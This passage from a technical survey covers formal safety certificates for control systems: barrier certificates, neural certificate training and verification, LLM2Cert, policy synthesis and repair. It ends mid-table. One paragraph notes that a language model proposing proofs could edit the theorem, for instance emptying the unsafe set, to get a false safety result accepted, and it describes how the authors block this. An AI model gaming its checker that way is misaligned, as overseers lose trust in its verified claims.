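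*Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) lists three remedies for numerical error: bounding it in advance, checking the result afterwards with exact methods, or solving the whole problem in exact arithmetic, which is feasible only for small problems. The second is the most practical, because checking a given polynomial is much easier than finding it. *Sharper and Simpler Nonlinear Interpolants for Program Verification* (2017) credits John Harrison with an early version, a loop that rounds the solver's output to fractions, checks them exactly and tries finer fractions if the check fails. *Exact safety verification of hybrid systems using sums-of-squares representation* refines the numerical solution, then recovers fractions that satisfy the conditions exactly.

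Zhu and colleagues find their certificates with Mosek, a numerical solver. They use the exact solver Z3 for a different purpose, to check that the invariants together cover the initial set. Anyone who relies on such a certificate should also use Z3 to check the three barrier conditions with the final, rounded coefficients.

In the most recent work, *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose certificates and accept one only if every condition has an exact proof, either from an SMT solver that returns "unsat" or from Lean, a proof assistant. One of their examples contains a cosine, but its certificate is simply 1 − x1² − x2². (Their sign convention is reversed, so the certificate is positive on the safe side.) The SMT solver cvc5 timed out on the boundary condition after 30 seconds, but Lean accepted the language model's third attempt at a proof. They verified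 81 of 105 problems, covering both stability and safety. SMT solvers alone would have left 22 of those 81 unproved.

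## Learned certificates and how they are verified

A polynomial certificate requires the user to choose a degree before the search, and the number of coefficients grows quickly with that degree. The 8-car platoon needed 735,471 coefficients at degree 8. A neural network can replace the polynomial. It computes a single number E(s) from the state and must meet the same barrier conditions. For the platoon, a network with 16 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons has 5,313 weights and constants, and the user can add neurons if that network is too simple. This certificate network is separate from any network that serves as the policy.

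The braking car has a very small one:

E = max(0, v − 1) + max(0, v − 2) + max(0, v − 3) + max(0, v − 4) + max(0, v − 5) − x

Each max is one ReLU neuron, and two more neurons can carry x to the output. At whole speeds up to 6, the five terms add up to the stopping distance v(v − 1)/2. One step of braking reduces this sum by max(0, v − 1), which is how far the car moves, so E doesn't change. Unlike the polynomial v(v − 1)/2 − x, the network also works for real-numbered speeds, because it can bend at v = 1, where the car's behaviour changes. It also doesn't need the extra distance that the polynomial v²/2 − x requires.

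Bends and curves of this kind can require a polynomial of high degree. For Darboux, a system with two variables, earlier work reported no certificate from semidefinite programming below degree 6. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) trained a network for this system without choosing a degree. Three of the other systems they test contain exponentials or trigonometric functions, which a polynomial method would first have to approximate or rewrite.

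However, the barrier conditions are not linear in the network's weights, so the search is no longer convex. It can get stuck, and its result needs a separate proof.

### Training on sampled states

The developer draws states from the initial set, the unsafe set and the rest of the state space, and trains the network to reduce a loss such as

L = mean of max(0, E(s)) over initial samples
 + mean of max(0, ε − E(s)) over unsafe samples
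 + mean of max(0, E(s′) − λ·E(s)) over sampled steps

where ε is a small positive margin and λ is the fixed factor from the polynomial case. Each term is zero when the samples satisfy its condition and grows with the size of the violation. Vertovec and colleagues use smoothed versions of such terms and train in two phases. The network first learns to separate safe states from unsafe ones, and only then does the loss include the condition on how E changes over time. They also give extra weight to the unsafe samples with the worst values.

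A loss of zero proves nothing about states outside the sample. Take the system x′ = 0.5x with the initial set |x| ≤ 1 and the unsafe set |x| ≥ 2. The function |x| − 1.5 is a valid certificate. Three more neurons can add the term

400·[max(0, x − 0.40) − 2·max(0, x − 0.41) + max(0, x − 0.42)]

which is zero except between 0.40 and 0.42, where it rises to a peak of 4. The sum is then positive at the initial state 0.41, so it is not a certificate. A hundred random samples from the initial set still have a 48 per cent chance of missing every initial state where the sum is positive. More variables make this worse. A faulty region that spans a tenth of the range of each of six variables fills only a millionth of the state space.

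Invalid candidates occur in practice. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) examined 24 networks on four systems and found seven of the networks invalid.

### The learner and the verifier

The usual remedy is a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a candidate on the current samples, and the verifier searches the whole state space for a state that violates one of the conditions. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the candidate is a certificate. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the samples and trains again.

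In the example with x′ = 0.5x, the learner adjusts only b in E = |x| − b. It starts with the samples 0 and 0.5 from the initial set and −3 and 3 from the unsafe set.

1. The learner proposes b = 0.8, which fits all four samples. The verifier returns the initial state x = 1, where E is 0.2.
2. The learner proposes b = 2.5, which also fits the new sample. The verifier returns the unsafe state x = 2, where E is −0.5.
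3. The learner proposes b = 1.5, and the verifier proves all three conditions.

The loop is not guaranteed to end. Each counterexample rules out only the candidates that fail at that state, and infinitely many others may remain. The verifier may also run out of time before it finds a violation or a proof. In tests by Kranzlmüller and colleagues, FOSSIL, a tool that uses this loop, needed an average of 17 rounds on a linear system with eight variables. A single round can include up to 1,000 training passes.

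### SMT solving

An SMT solver can verify the certificate if the network and the dynamics are written as a formula. For the braking car's network, the solver checks the step condition by searching for a state with a speed of at most 6, E(s) ≤ 0 and E(s′) > 0. Splitting the neurons into active and inactive cases can take exponential time, as in reachability analysis, although the solver can often discard many cases together. If the policy is also a network, its neurons add more cases.

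Smooth activation functions such as tanh cannot be split into finitely many linear cases, so researchers often use dReal, a solver that handles exponentials and trigonometric functions up to a numerical tolerance δ. An "unsat" result proves that the query has no solution. A "δ-sat" result means only that a slightly weakened version of the query has a solution, so the state dReal returns may not be a real violation.

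Verification time rises steeply even for small networks. Vertovec and colleagues ran dReal on certificates with two hidden layers of 64 tanh neurons. It took 635 seconds for one system and 1,820 for another, and timed out on a third. It also timed out on a fourth system, whose network had layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. All four systems have at most three state variables.

### Dividing a ReLU network into linear regions

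A ReLU network is linear in any region where the same neurons stay active. The braking car's network changes slope at speeds 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it has six linear regions. Between speeds 3 and 4, for example, E equals 3v − 6 − x. Ren and colleagues check such regions one by one for systems in continuous time.

Their condition concerns only the regions that the boundary E = 0 passes through. In each of these regions, E has a constant gradient w and changes at the rate w·f(s), where f gives the dynamics. The set where E ≤ 0 is an invariant if and only if w·f(s) ≤ 0 at every point of the boundary E = 0 in every such region. (They use the opposite sign for E.) A violation therefore proves that the candidate is invalid.

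Suppose two variables x and y decay towards zero, with dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −y, and E = |x| + |y| − 1. The boundary is a diamond with one side in each quadrant. Where both variables are positive, the slope w of E is (1, 1), so w·f is −(x + y), which equals −1 on the boundary. The other three quadrants give the same result, so the diamond is an invariant. E has no single slope at the corner (1, 0), but it is enough to check the slopes on both sides. Some earlier methods assume a value for the slope at such points, which Ren and colleagues criticise as lacking rigour.

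The algorithm has three steps:

1. Choose one point where E is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halve the segment between them until it leads to a region on the boundary.
2. Find the faces of that region that the boundary crosses, move through them to the neighbouring regions, and repeat until no new region appears.
3. In each region, search for a boundary point where w·f(s) is positive. Linear dynamics need only linear programming. For polynomial dynamics Z3 can decide the question exactly, while other dynamics require dReal.

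The second step finds every relevant region only if the boundary is connected. The number of regions is what makes the method expensive. A single layer of 32 neurons can divide a plane into at most 529 regions, but it can divide a four-dimensional space into 41,449. The boundary crosses only some of these, yet the running times show how fast the work grows:

| System | State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Time | Certificate |
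|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 32 | 4 s | valid |
| Arch3 | 2 | 96, 96 | 774 s | invalid |
| Complex | 3 | 32 | 5 s | valid |
| Complex | 3 | 96, 96 | 19,686 s | valid |
| Linear4d | 4 | 32 | 88 s | valid |
| Linear4d | 4 | 48 | 9,993 s | valid |
| Decay | 6 | 20 | 19,842 s | valid |
| Decay | 6 | 12, 12 | 31,113 s | invalid |

Verifying a certificate with twenty neurons in six dimensions took five and a half hours. This is still an improvement over an exact method from 2023, which also examines every combination of regions that meet at the boundary. That method verified only five of the 24 certificates, gave no answer for thirteen, and ran out of memory on the other six.

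### Bounds over small pieces of the state space

Vertovec and colleagues avoid listing the regions by cutting the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and calculating linear bounds over each one. They bound E with the same kind of propagation that reachability tools use for a policy network. The condition on the boundary also involves the dynamics and the slopes of E, so the verifier must bound both of these and then their product.

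A product is not linear, but it lies above a linear function. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

a·b ≥ a₀·b + a·b₀ − a₀·b₀

The verifier combines inequalities of this type, known as McCormick relaxations, into one linear bound for the whole condition. For each piece, the bounds may prove that the condition holds or that the piece lies outside the invariant, where the condition does not apply. They may also prove a violation, which refutes the candidate. If the bounds are too loose to prove any of these, the verifier splits the piece in two along its longest edge and checks each half.

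This took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on the two certificates that had taken dReal 635 and 1,820 seconds. The network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds on a modest graphics card. The method therefore scales well to larger networks, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Across six systems with two to four variables, the verifier examined between 1,432 and about three million pieces, and the hardest case took 36 minutes.

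The certificates in this study are control barrier functions, which establish a controlled invariant set rather than the safety of a given policy.

### Training on sets instead of samples

Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine learning and verification. Their loss has the same three parts, but each part uses a bound over a whole set instead of values at sampled states. For instance, they pass a zonotope that encloses the unsafe set through the network and penalise the lower bound of the output if it is not positive. If the total loss reaches zero, all the conditions hold everywhere and the certificate needs no further check.

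The condition on the boundary is the difficult part because the boundary moves whenever the weights change. At every training step, the program splits the state space into zonotopes and discards those that provably contain no point with E = 0. The remaining zonotopes cover the boundary, and the program bounds the rate of change of E over each one.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested set-based training on 13 systems with two to nine variables, using ten random initialisations for each. Every run succeeded, and average times ranged from half a second to 19 seconds. On the linear system with eight variables, set-based training took 1.0 second. FOSSIL took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten runs, while PRoTECT, a sum-of-squares tool, took 67.8 seconds. FOSSIL was faster than set-based training on four of the 13 systems, although Kranzlmüller and colleagues describe it as consistently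 slower. On one of those four, which has exponential dynamics, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19.

The perfect success rate also depends on settings such as the number of layers and how finely the boundary is covered. In a separate experiment on the exponential system, a purely linear network never succeeded. A network with two hidden layers failed in all ten runs with a coarse covering of the boundary and succeeded in nine of ten with a finer one. On a linear system with four variables, adding layers made training slower and less reliable. Users will probably need to try several combinations of settings for a new system.

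### Thousands of variables in monotone systems

All these verifiers scale poorly with the number of state variables. Alavi and colleagues avoid most of this problem for monotone systems, whose transition rule preserves an ordering of the states. They divide the state space into boxes and train a network that must respect the same ordering because its weights cannot be negative and it combines features only by taking maximums and minimums.

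The braking car shows why checking a few corners is then enough. In the box with distances from 10 to 12 metres and speeds from 3 to 4, the worst corner is (10, 4). Braking takes the car from there to (7, 3), where E = v(v − 1)/2 − x is −4. Every other state in the box leads to a state at least as far from the wall and no faster, where E is also at most −4. Simulating one step therefore checks the condition for all of the infinitely many states in the box. The program likewise checks the worst corner of a box in the initial set and the best corner of a box in the unsafe set.

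On a model of interacting populations, the time rose only from 5 seconds with two variables to 10 seconds with 100, and the number of simulated points rose from 9 to 107. A counterexample-guided method and one based on dense sampling both solved the two-variable case, but neither converged within 12 hours with three variables. The largest test, a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators based on a European power grid, took 787 seconds. For a road with 1,000 sections, combining the certificate with k-induction over 50,000 steps took 542 seconds.

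These results don't carry over to most robots. The unsafe set has to consist of states with too much of some quantity, such as traffic density or drug concentration. A pendulum's unsafe set does not have this form because the pendulum can fall to either side. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. The larger system may be harder to prove safe, since it can behave in ways the original cannot. Their method also assumes that the system is monotone and that the simulator computes each step correctly.

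### Hamilton-Jacobi certificates with a fixed backup controller

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives the certificate a physical meaning. Let h(s) be a function with h(s) ≤ 0 exactly when s is safe. The value V(s) is the largest h on the trajectory that starts from s, so V(s) ≤ 0 means the whole trajectory is safe. The full theory assumes the best possible controller, but the definition also works for a fixed one. For the braking car, with h = −x, the value is V = v(v − 1)/2 − x, the same function that served as a barrier certificate. It is −4 at (10, 4), where the car stops four metres from the wall, and 6 at (9, 6), where the car ends up six metres past the wall.

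Computing V on a grid is feasible only with a few variables, so researchers train a network to approximate it and then verify the result. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixed-integer linear program as the verifier. The program represents each ReLU neuron with a binary variable and searches for a violating state. Each call can take a lot of computation, so it helps to remove as many violations as possible beforehand.

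An earlier method searches for violations by following gradients from individual states, which can miss distant ones. Clement and colleagues instead sample the whole state space, label each sample by whether it violates a condition, and train randomised decision trees on the labels. The trees mark out boxes that probably contain violations. The program draws states from these boxes, checks each one exactly, and trains the network on the real violations. It calls the verifier when it has found no new violations for a while. Errors in the trees don't affect the proof, which comes only from the verifier.

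The effect appears in averages over three random initialisations. The certified share is the percentage of states that the certificate covers, out of those found safe in a 100-step simulation.

| System | State variables | Time, gradient search | Time, enumeration | Certified share, gradient search | Certified share, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 219 s | 108 s | 96.9% | 97.4% |
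| Unicycle | 3 | 5,793 s | 1,287 s | 94.3% | 94.6% |
| RoboRacer | 4 | none in 150 min | 1,729 s | – | 61.6% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 8,326 s | 1,970 s | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 7,955 s | 1,732 s | 49.0% | 69.9% |

Enumeration was faster than gradient search on every system, although gradient search times vary so much between runs that the exact ratios mean little. Enumeration did not enlarge the cart-pole's certified region, which Clement and colleagues attribute to the region's curved edges fitting badly into boxes. Replacing the trees with purely random samples produced no certificate for the robot arm within 5,000 iterations, whereas enumeration needed about 2,100.

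RoboRacer is a one-tenth-scale car that has to pass obstacles. Its backup policy is a linear quadratic regulator, which multiplies the state by fixed coefficients and limits the result to the available steering range. The certificate turns this regulator into a shield. The shield allows the original policy's action if it leads to a state with V ≤ 0, and otherwise uses the regulator's action. In five simulated runs with random obstacles, the original policy crashed every time and the regulator alone crashed four times. The shielded car never crashed, and the shield intervened in 58 per cent of the steps on average. The certificate covers only starts inside its certified region and a corridor of constant width, so the regulator's crashes don't contradict it, and the shielded car's five successful runs are experimental evidence rather than proven results.

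### Certificates proposed by a language model

The proposer can be a language model instead of a trained certificate network. In the LLM2Cert system of Cao and colleagues, a language model writes a formula for the certificate and, where needed, a policy. LLM2Cert splits the barrier conditions into separate statements and tests them on sampled states, which quickly eliminates many wrong candidates. It then sends each remaining statement to an SMT solver or to the proof assistant Lean. If the solver returns "sat", the counterexample goes back to the language model. If the solver runs out of time or returns "δ-sat", the statement goes to Lean, where a language model tries to write a proof and uses Lean's error messages to correct it.

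Lean can succeed with an argument that the solvers miss, as it did in the cosine example from the previous section. In the sign convention used here, the certificate is E = x₁² + x₂² − 1. On the boundary, where x₁² + x₂² = 1, E decreases at the rate

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (x₁²/5 − 7/5)·x₁x₂ + (2/5)·(1 + cos x₁)·x₂²

Both x₁² and x₂² are at most 1, so the first two terms together are at least x₁² + x₂², which is 1. The third term is at least −7/10, because x₁x₂ lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The last term is never negative, because a cosine is at least −1. E therefore decreases at a rate of at least 3/10, and proving this requires no approximation of the cosine.

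Of the 105 test problems, 80 come from earlier literature. Twenty-five of the 105 have five or more state variables, including 7 from the literature. A single proposal without feedback solved 60 per cent of the problems, and the full loop solved 77 per cent. For the rest, the program reports only that its search has ended, which does not show whether those systems are safe.

A language model can make mistakes or produce a convincing but false argument. This does no harm if the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false statement. If a formula satisfies the barrier conditions, the system is safe regardless of how the formula was produced. A bad proposal wastes time, and at worst the search finds nothing. The same is true of a badly trained network or a rounded polynomial.

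The proposer must not be able to change what the checker proves. A language model that could edit the theorem might replace the unsafe set with an empty one and then give a valid proof of the altered theorem. Cao and colleagues therefore fix the definitions and the theorem statement, and let the model write only the body of the proof. They reject any proof that contains a placeholder or adds an axiom beyond Lean's standard ones. They have also proved in Lean that the conditions for each type of problem imply the property being verified. The user still has to trust Lean's small proof-checking core, the SMT solvers and the program that translates the problem into formulas.

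## Synthesising a backup policy when the check fails

When no tool can certify the original policy, the user can look for a different policy that is easier to certify. The Duffing oscillator, a standard test system with a spring that stiffens as it stretches, shows what makes a policy easy. Its state is a position x and a velocity y, and they change at the rates

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −0.6y − x − x³ + a

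where a is the action. Suppose the policy is linear, so that a = θ1·x + θ2·y with known numbers θ1 and θ2. Both rates are then polynomials, and so is the state after one short step. Inserting that state into a certificate E of degree 4 gives a polynomial of degree 12, so the step condition is a polynomial inequality that a sum-of-squares solver can work on. If a neural network computes a, the action is no longer a polynomial in x and y, and this method does not apply. Fixing θ1 and θ2 before the search for E also keeps the search convex.

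A backup policy only has to keep the system safe. Zhu and colleagues infer that linear policies may be expressive enough for this even where they are too simple to perform well. They base this on earlier experiments in which a robot with a linear policy could stand up but could not learn to walk efficiently.

### Fitting a linear policy to the network

The user supplies a template for the policy, also called a sketch, such as

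P(s) = θ1·x1 + θ2·x2 + … + θn·xn + θn+1

where x1 to xn are the state variables. Zhu and colleagues choose the coefficients so that P imitates the neural policy π. They run the system under P and give each state it visits a score:

−(P(s) − π(s))² if s is outside Su, and −M if s is in Su

where M is a large number. The total score d is highest when P stays out of the unsafe set and acts much like the network. All coefficients start at zero, and a random search improves them in three steps:

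1. Draw a random direction δ in the space of coefficients.
2. Run the system with the coefficients θ + νδ and again with θ − νδ, where ν is a small number, and compute the two scores d₊ and d₋.
3. Replace θ by θ + α·(d₊ − d₋)/ν·δ, where α is the learning rate, and repeat until θ settles.

In a simple example, the policy has one coefficient, P(s) = θs, and every run visits just the states 1 and 2, where the network's actions are −3 and −6. The score is −5(θ + 3)². With θ = 0, δ = 1 and ν = 0.1, the scores at θ = 0.1 and θ = −0.1 are −48.05 and −42.05. Their difference divided by ν is −60, so a learning rate of 0.01 moves θ to −0.6. The next step with the same δ gives −1.08, and the search approaches −3, where P matches the network exactly.

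The sampled states come from running P, not the network. A small error by P can take the system to states that the network would never visit, and P has to act sensibly there too. The penalty M still affects only the sampled runs, so a high score doesn't prove that P is safe.

### Splitting the initial set

A verifier therefore looks for a barrier certificate for P. If it finds none, Zhu and colleagues try again with fewer starting states, in a form of counterexample-guided synthesis. A counterexample here is a start for which the program has no safety proof yet, whether or not a crash is possible from it. The complete loop is:

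1. Look for a start s0 in S0 that no stored invariant contains. If there is none, stop.
2. Take as the region all starts within a radius r of s0. Initially r is the diameter of S0, so the region is the whole of S0.
3. Fit a linear policy to runs that begin in the region, and search for an invariant that contains the region and no unsafe state.
4. If the search fails, halve r and go back to step 3. If it succeeds, store the policy with its invariant and go back to step 1.

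Halving the region relaxes only one of the three conditions on an invariant, the one on initial states. The invariant may extend far beyond the region, so a few invariants can be enough to cover S0.

### The Duffing oscillator, step by step

In the example by Zhu and colleagues, the oscillator starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. A state is unsafe if x or y is outside the range from −5 to 5. The policy template is θ1·x + θ2·y, and the certificates have degree 4.

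The loop first samples the start (−0.46, −0.36). It has to shrink the region around this start before it finds a policy that it can verify:

P1 = 0.39x − 1.41y

The invariant consists of the states with E1 ≤ 0, where

E1 = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680.

This set does not contain the start (2.249, 2), where E1 is about 1,129. The loop therefore searches again around that point and finds

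P2 = 0.88x − 2.34y

E2 = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619.

At (2.249, 2), E2 is about −164. Every start now lies in at least one of the two invariants, and the loop stops. Evaluating both polynomials at the corners of S0 shows how they divide the work:

| Start | E1 | E2 | Policy with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2.5, −2) | −1 | 213 | P1 |
| (−2.5, 2) | −62 | 105 | P1 |
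| (2.5, −2) | 561 | −105 | P2 |
| (2.5, 2) | 1,678 | −7 | P2 |

The paper gives the coefficients to one decimal place, which is too coarse to use. The value of −1 at one corner could change sign with more decimals. The printed E1 is also negative at (0, −40), an unsafe state, perhaps because rounding removed a small y⁴ term. Anyone who builds a shield from such an invariant has to keep and check the full-precision coefficients.

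### Why the combined program is safe

The resulting program goes through its list of invariants, finds the first one that contains the current state, and uses the matching policy. For the oscillator, it uses P1 if E1 ≤ 0, and otherwise P2 if E2 ≤ 0. Zhu and colleagues state as a theorem that the union of the invariants is an inductive invariant for this program. They print no proof with it, but a short one exists:

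- The loop stops only when the invariants cover S0, so the union contains every initial state.
- None of the invariants contains an unsafe state, so their union doesn't either.
- Let s be a state in the union, and let number i be the first invariant on the list that contains s. The program uses policy i in this state. The system cannot leave invariant i under policy i, so the next state is again in invariant i and therefore in the union. If there is a disturbance, this holds for each of its admissible values.

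The last step also limits how often the program can change policies. Since the next state is in invariant i, the first invariant that contains it is invariant i or an earlier one. The index can therefore fall during a run but never rise, so a program with n policies switches at most n − 1 times. The Duffing program can switch only once, from P2 to P1.

The proof still works if the same policy appears on the list several times with different invariants. In the oscillator example, reversing the signs of x and y reverses the sign of P2's action and of both rates of change, and leaves the unsafe set unchanged, so reflecting P2's invariant through the origin gives another invariant for P2. E2 is at most 0 on the entire right half of S0, so the original invariant covers that half and the reflected one covers the left half. P2 is therefore safe from every state in S0, and the program doesn't need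 P1.

Zhu and colleagues say that neither policy is safe by itself on all initial states, but their invariant for P2 contradicts this if the version with full coefficients is valid. The loop missed the program that uses P2 alone because it required P2's invariant to contain only a region around (2.249, 2). It also fits a new policy for every uncovered start and never tries an existing one there. A program may therefore contain more policies than the system needs.

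### When the loop stops

The loop is sound, because everything it returns has a proof, but it may run forever. If S0 contains an unrecoverable state, the loop keeps halving the region around it, because no policy is safe from there. This would happen with the car if the user allowed an initial speed of 7. It can also happen around a safe initial state if the template is too weak.

The loop stops if there is some radius ρ such that the search succeeds for every region of radius ρ or less. Each success then covers at least all starts within ρ/2 of the sampled start. The next sampled start lies outside all the regions covered so far, so any two sampled starts are more than ρ/2 apart. A bounded initial set has room for only finitely many such points. Their number can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, however, so the condition gives no useful limit on running time for large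 systems.

Zhu and colleagues needed few policies. The loop succeeded on all 15 of their main benchmarks, and a single linear policy was enough on 11 of them. The table shows the eight benchmarks where the neural policy failed in simulation and that have at least two policies or at least four state variables. It omits lane keeping, which also meets these criteria, because it closely resembles self-driving.

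| Benchmark | State variables | Policies | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 67 s |
| Pendulum, 23-degree limit | 2 | 3 | 1,107 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | 998 s |
| Self-driving | 4 | 1 | 185 s |
| 4-car platoon | 8 | 4 | 609 s |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 1,217 s |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 618 s |

The number of variables doesn't predict the difficulty well. The pendulum has only two variables, but it took almost as long as the 16-variable platoon, probably because its 23-degree limit is only 3 degrees above the initial 20 degrees. The 4-car platoon needed four policies, while the 8-car platoon needed only one.

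Synthesis also helps when the environment changes after training. When Zhu and colleagues tested altered environments, synthesising a new policy and invariant took between 239 and 581 seconds, whereas training the original networks had taken at least 1,500 seconds. The original networks did not have to change.

### Choosing a template

The user chooses the form of each policy and the degree of the certificates, and the loop adds branches to the program as needed. Zhu and colleagues used linear policies for all their benchmarks, so linear policies are a reasonable first choice.

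The template θ1·x + θ2·v has no constant term, so doubling the state doubles the action. It therefore cannot express the car's simplest safe policy, which is always to brake with a = −1. If the loop keeps halving its region, the user can't tell from this alone whether to add a constant, raise the degree of the certificate or remove from S0 a start from which no policy is safe. It is sensible to set a minimum radius and then examine the start at which the loop stopped.

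A linear formula can also produce an action too large for the motor. If the motor delivers less, the real closed loop differs from the one in the proof. The user should therefore calculate the largest action the policy can produce within its invariant and compare it with the motor's limit.

### Why imitate the network at all?

The proof of safety refers only to the linear policies and their invariants, so finding them does not require the neural network. Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for not training a linear policy directly with reinforcement learning. First, they found it difficult, if not impossible, to obtain a single linear policy that is safe for the pendulum with a 23-degree limit. Second, policy-gradient training and random search both failed to produce a linear policy that keeps the pendulum up with actions strictly between −1 and 1, despite many attempts to tune the learning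 rates and rewards. When they instead searched for a linear policy that imitates a trained neural policy, they quickly found one that met the action limit.

Needing several branches is a reason to split the initial set S0, but not necessarily to imitate a network, because a user could split S0 the same way and train a linear policy directly on each part. The experiment with limited actions is better evidence for imitation, though Zhu and colleagues do not report the number of attempts or a success rate. They also expect a shield built by imitating the network to interrupt it less often, which would be useful even where direct training works.

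Another candidate is the linear quadratic regulator, which requires no learning. Zhu and colleagues found that such regulators often violated the safety constraints, because their calculation ignores the unsafe set. A regulator can still serve as a backup within a region where it has a certificate, as in the RoboRacer experiments.

### Training a policy and its certificate together

A developer who doesn't need to keep the original policy can train a new one that comes with a proof. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, train a policy network and a certificate network together. Each has one hidden layer, with 5 ReLU neurons in the policy network and 10 neurons using a smoothed ReLU in the certificate network. The loss penalises violations of the barrier conditions at points on a grid, so training requires no simulated trajectories.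 The condition that E must decrease on the boundary depends on both networks, so training can adjust either network to fit the other.

Once the loss reaches zero, the SMT solver iSAT3 looks for a violation anywhere in the state space. If verification fails, Zhao and colleagues increase the margins by which the samples must satisfy the conditions, and continue training. For a car that follows a straight path, the first pair of networks failed. Zhao and colleagues then required E to fall at a rate of at least 0.01 at sampled points near the boundary, and the next pair passed.

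| System | State variables | Training time (mean of five runs) | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-following car | 2 | 26 s | 8 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 219 s | 15 s |
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 219 s | 5 s |
| Bicycle | 3 | 766 s | 1,345 s |
| Academic example | 3 | 891 s | 6,071 s |

The Duffing oscillator has the same initial set and safety limits as in the example by Zhu and colleagues, and here one policy with one certificate covers all of S0. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhao and colleagues prove safety for a policy that adjusts its action continuously. Training times also vary from run to run, ranging from 48 to 851 seconds on the oscillator.

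Verification is the bottleneck. It took an hour and 41 minutes for a system with three variables, although the two networks have only 15 hidden neurons in total. Zhu and colleagues certified linear policies for systems of up to 18 variables, so joint training is currently more attractive for small systems.

A new policy must also do the old one's job, which the barrier conditions don't ensure. The path-following car stayed within the permitted 5 units of the path but ended up far from it. A larger safety margin reduced the error, though it still settled above 0.5. The car followed the path closely only after Zhao and colleagues added loss terms that reward coming to rest at the desired point and nowhere else.

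### Verification during reinforcement learning

Training on sampled points and trajectories can miss the worst case, even if a verifier detects the error afterwards. Marvel, a framework presented in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning with Formal Verification*, puts the verifier inside the training loop. It over-approximates the closed-loop behaviour, measures how much this over-approximation violates safety, and reduces the violation with a method similar to gradient descent. This measure approximates a worst-case loss, whereas the penalty M in the random search applies only to unsafe states that a sampled run visits.

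The policies are short programs, as in the work of Zhu and colleagues, but the branches can have a different form. Wang and Zhu (2023) show one for an oscillator that sets a = 6.79x1 − 8.56x2 + 0.35 if 28.33x1 + 4.23x2 + 4.16 ≥ 0, and a = 11.01x1 − 13.50x2 + 8.71 otherwise. A straight line separates the two branches, so choosing between them takes less computation than evaluating a polynomial of degree 4. However, this kind of synthesis has to alternate between reachability analysis and changes to the policy, and Wang and Zhu name the computation needed for verification as one of its main difficulties.

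VEL-∞ applies verified training to tasks that repeat for ever. Wang and Zhu, in *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks*, illustrate it with an agent in a three-by-three grid of rooms. The agent must first reach one room and then keep circling through four others without touching a wall. VEL-∞ treats each move between rooms as a separate subtask and handles it in three stages:

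1. Train a network for the move with ordinary reinforcement learning, and estimate the number of steps H that it takes.
2. Fit a time-varying linear policy a = K(t)·s + b(t) to the network, with separate coefficients for each of the H steps. The fit must reduce both the difference from the network and the worst violation that the verifier finds.
3. Accept the policy only if the computed reachable sets avoid the walls and the last one lies inside the target region.

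The last reachable set of each move becomes the set of starting states for the next. The reachable set at the end of a lap must lie inside the set where the lap began, so that the agent can always complete another lap. This is an inductive argument over whole laps instead of single steps. It proves that the agent will keep returning to each room indefinitely, a requirement that can't be expressed as a set of unsafe states to avoid.

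VEL-∞ produced verified policies for all eight tasks in six simulated environments, including a quadrotor with six state variables. In one subtask, the trained network ran into a wall, but the linear policy derived from it passed verification. When Wang and Zhu lengthened the quadrotor's circuit from three moves to six, the amount of training grew only linearly.

The method needs known dynamics made up of polynomial and trigonometric terms, and a bound on the disturbance. The linear policies replace the networks completely, so any performance lost in the fitting cannot be recovered. With a shield, the network would still choose most of the actions.

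### Repairing only the parts that fail

Sometimes the original policy needs only a few corrections. ReachECO, the repair method of Kresse and colleagues, searches for them by working backwards from a failure. Because its policies assign one action to each grid cell, it can change the action for a single cell without changing the others.

The car's crash from (20, 0) shows how the search works if each state counts as a cell. The original policy takes the car from (1, 4) to the unsafe state (−2, 3). No other action at (1, 4) avoids the wall, so the search goes back to (5, 5), where no action keeps the car safe for two steps. One step earlier, at (10, 4), braking still avoids the wall, so the repair changes the action there from +1 to −1.

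For real systems, ReachECO does this with boxes of states and also records regions that it has found unrecoverable. Because two failures may require different actions in the same cell, a constraint solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all requirements, with a preference for actions close to the original ones. If no such choice exists, the search goes back further. After each repair, the reachability analysis resumes from the earliest step that the repair could affect.

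Kresse and colleagues prove that any policy ReachECO returns is safe for the certified horizon. They also prove that the method stops if the numbers of cells, actions and time steps are finite. If the search is exhaustive, it finds a repair whenever some choice of actions for the same cells would pass its reachability check. Both results assume that the constraint solver never misses a solution, for instance by running out of time. In practice, the search usually tries only some of the possible actions.

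An experiment on cruise control compared ReachECO with retraining, using five policies per method. The initial set covered about 96 per cent of the states from which braking can prevent a collision.

| Method | Certified | Time | Share of policy changed |
|---|---|---|---|
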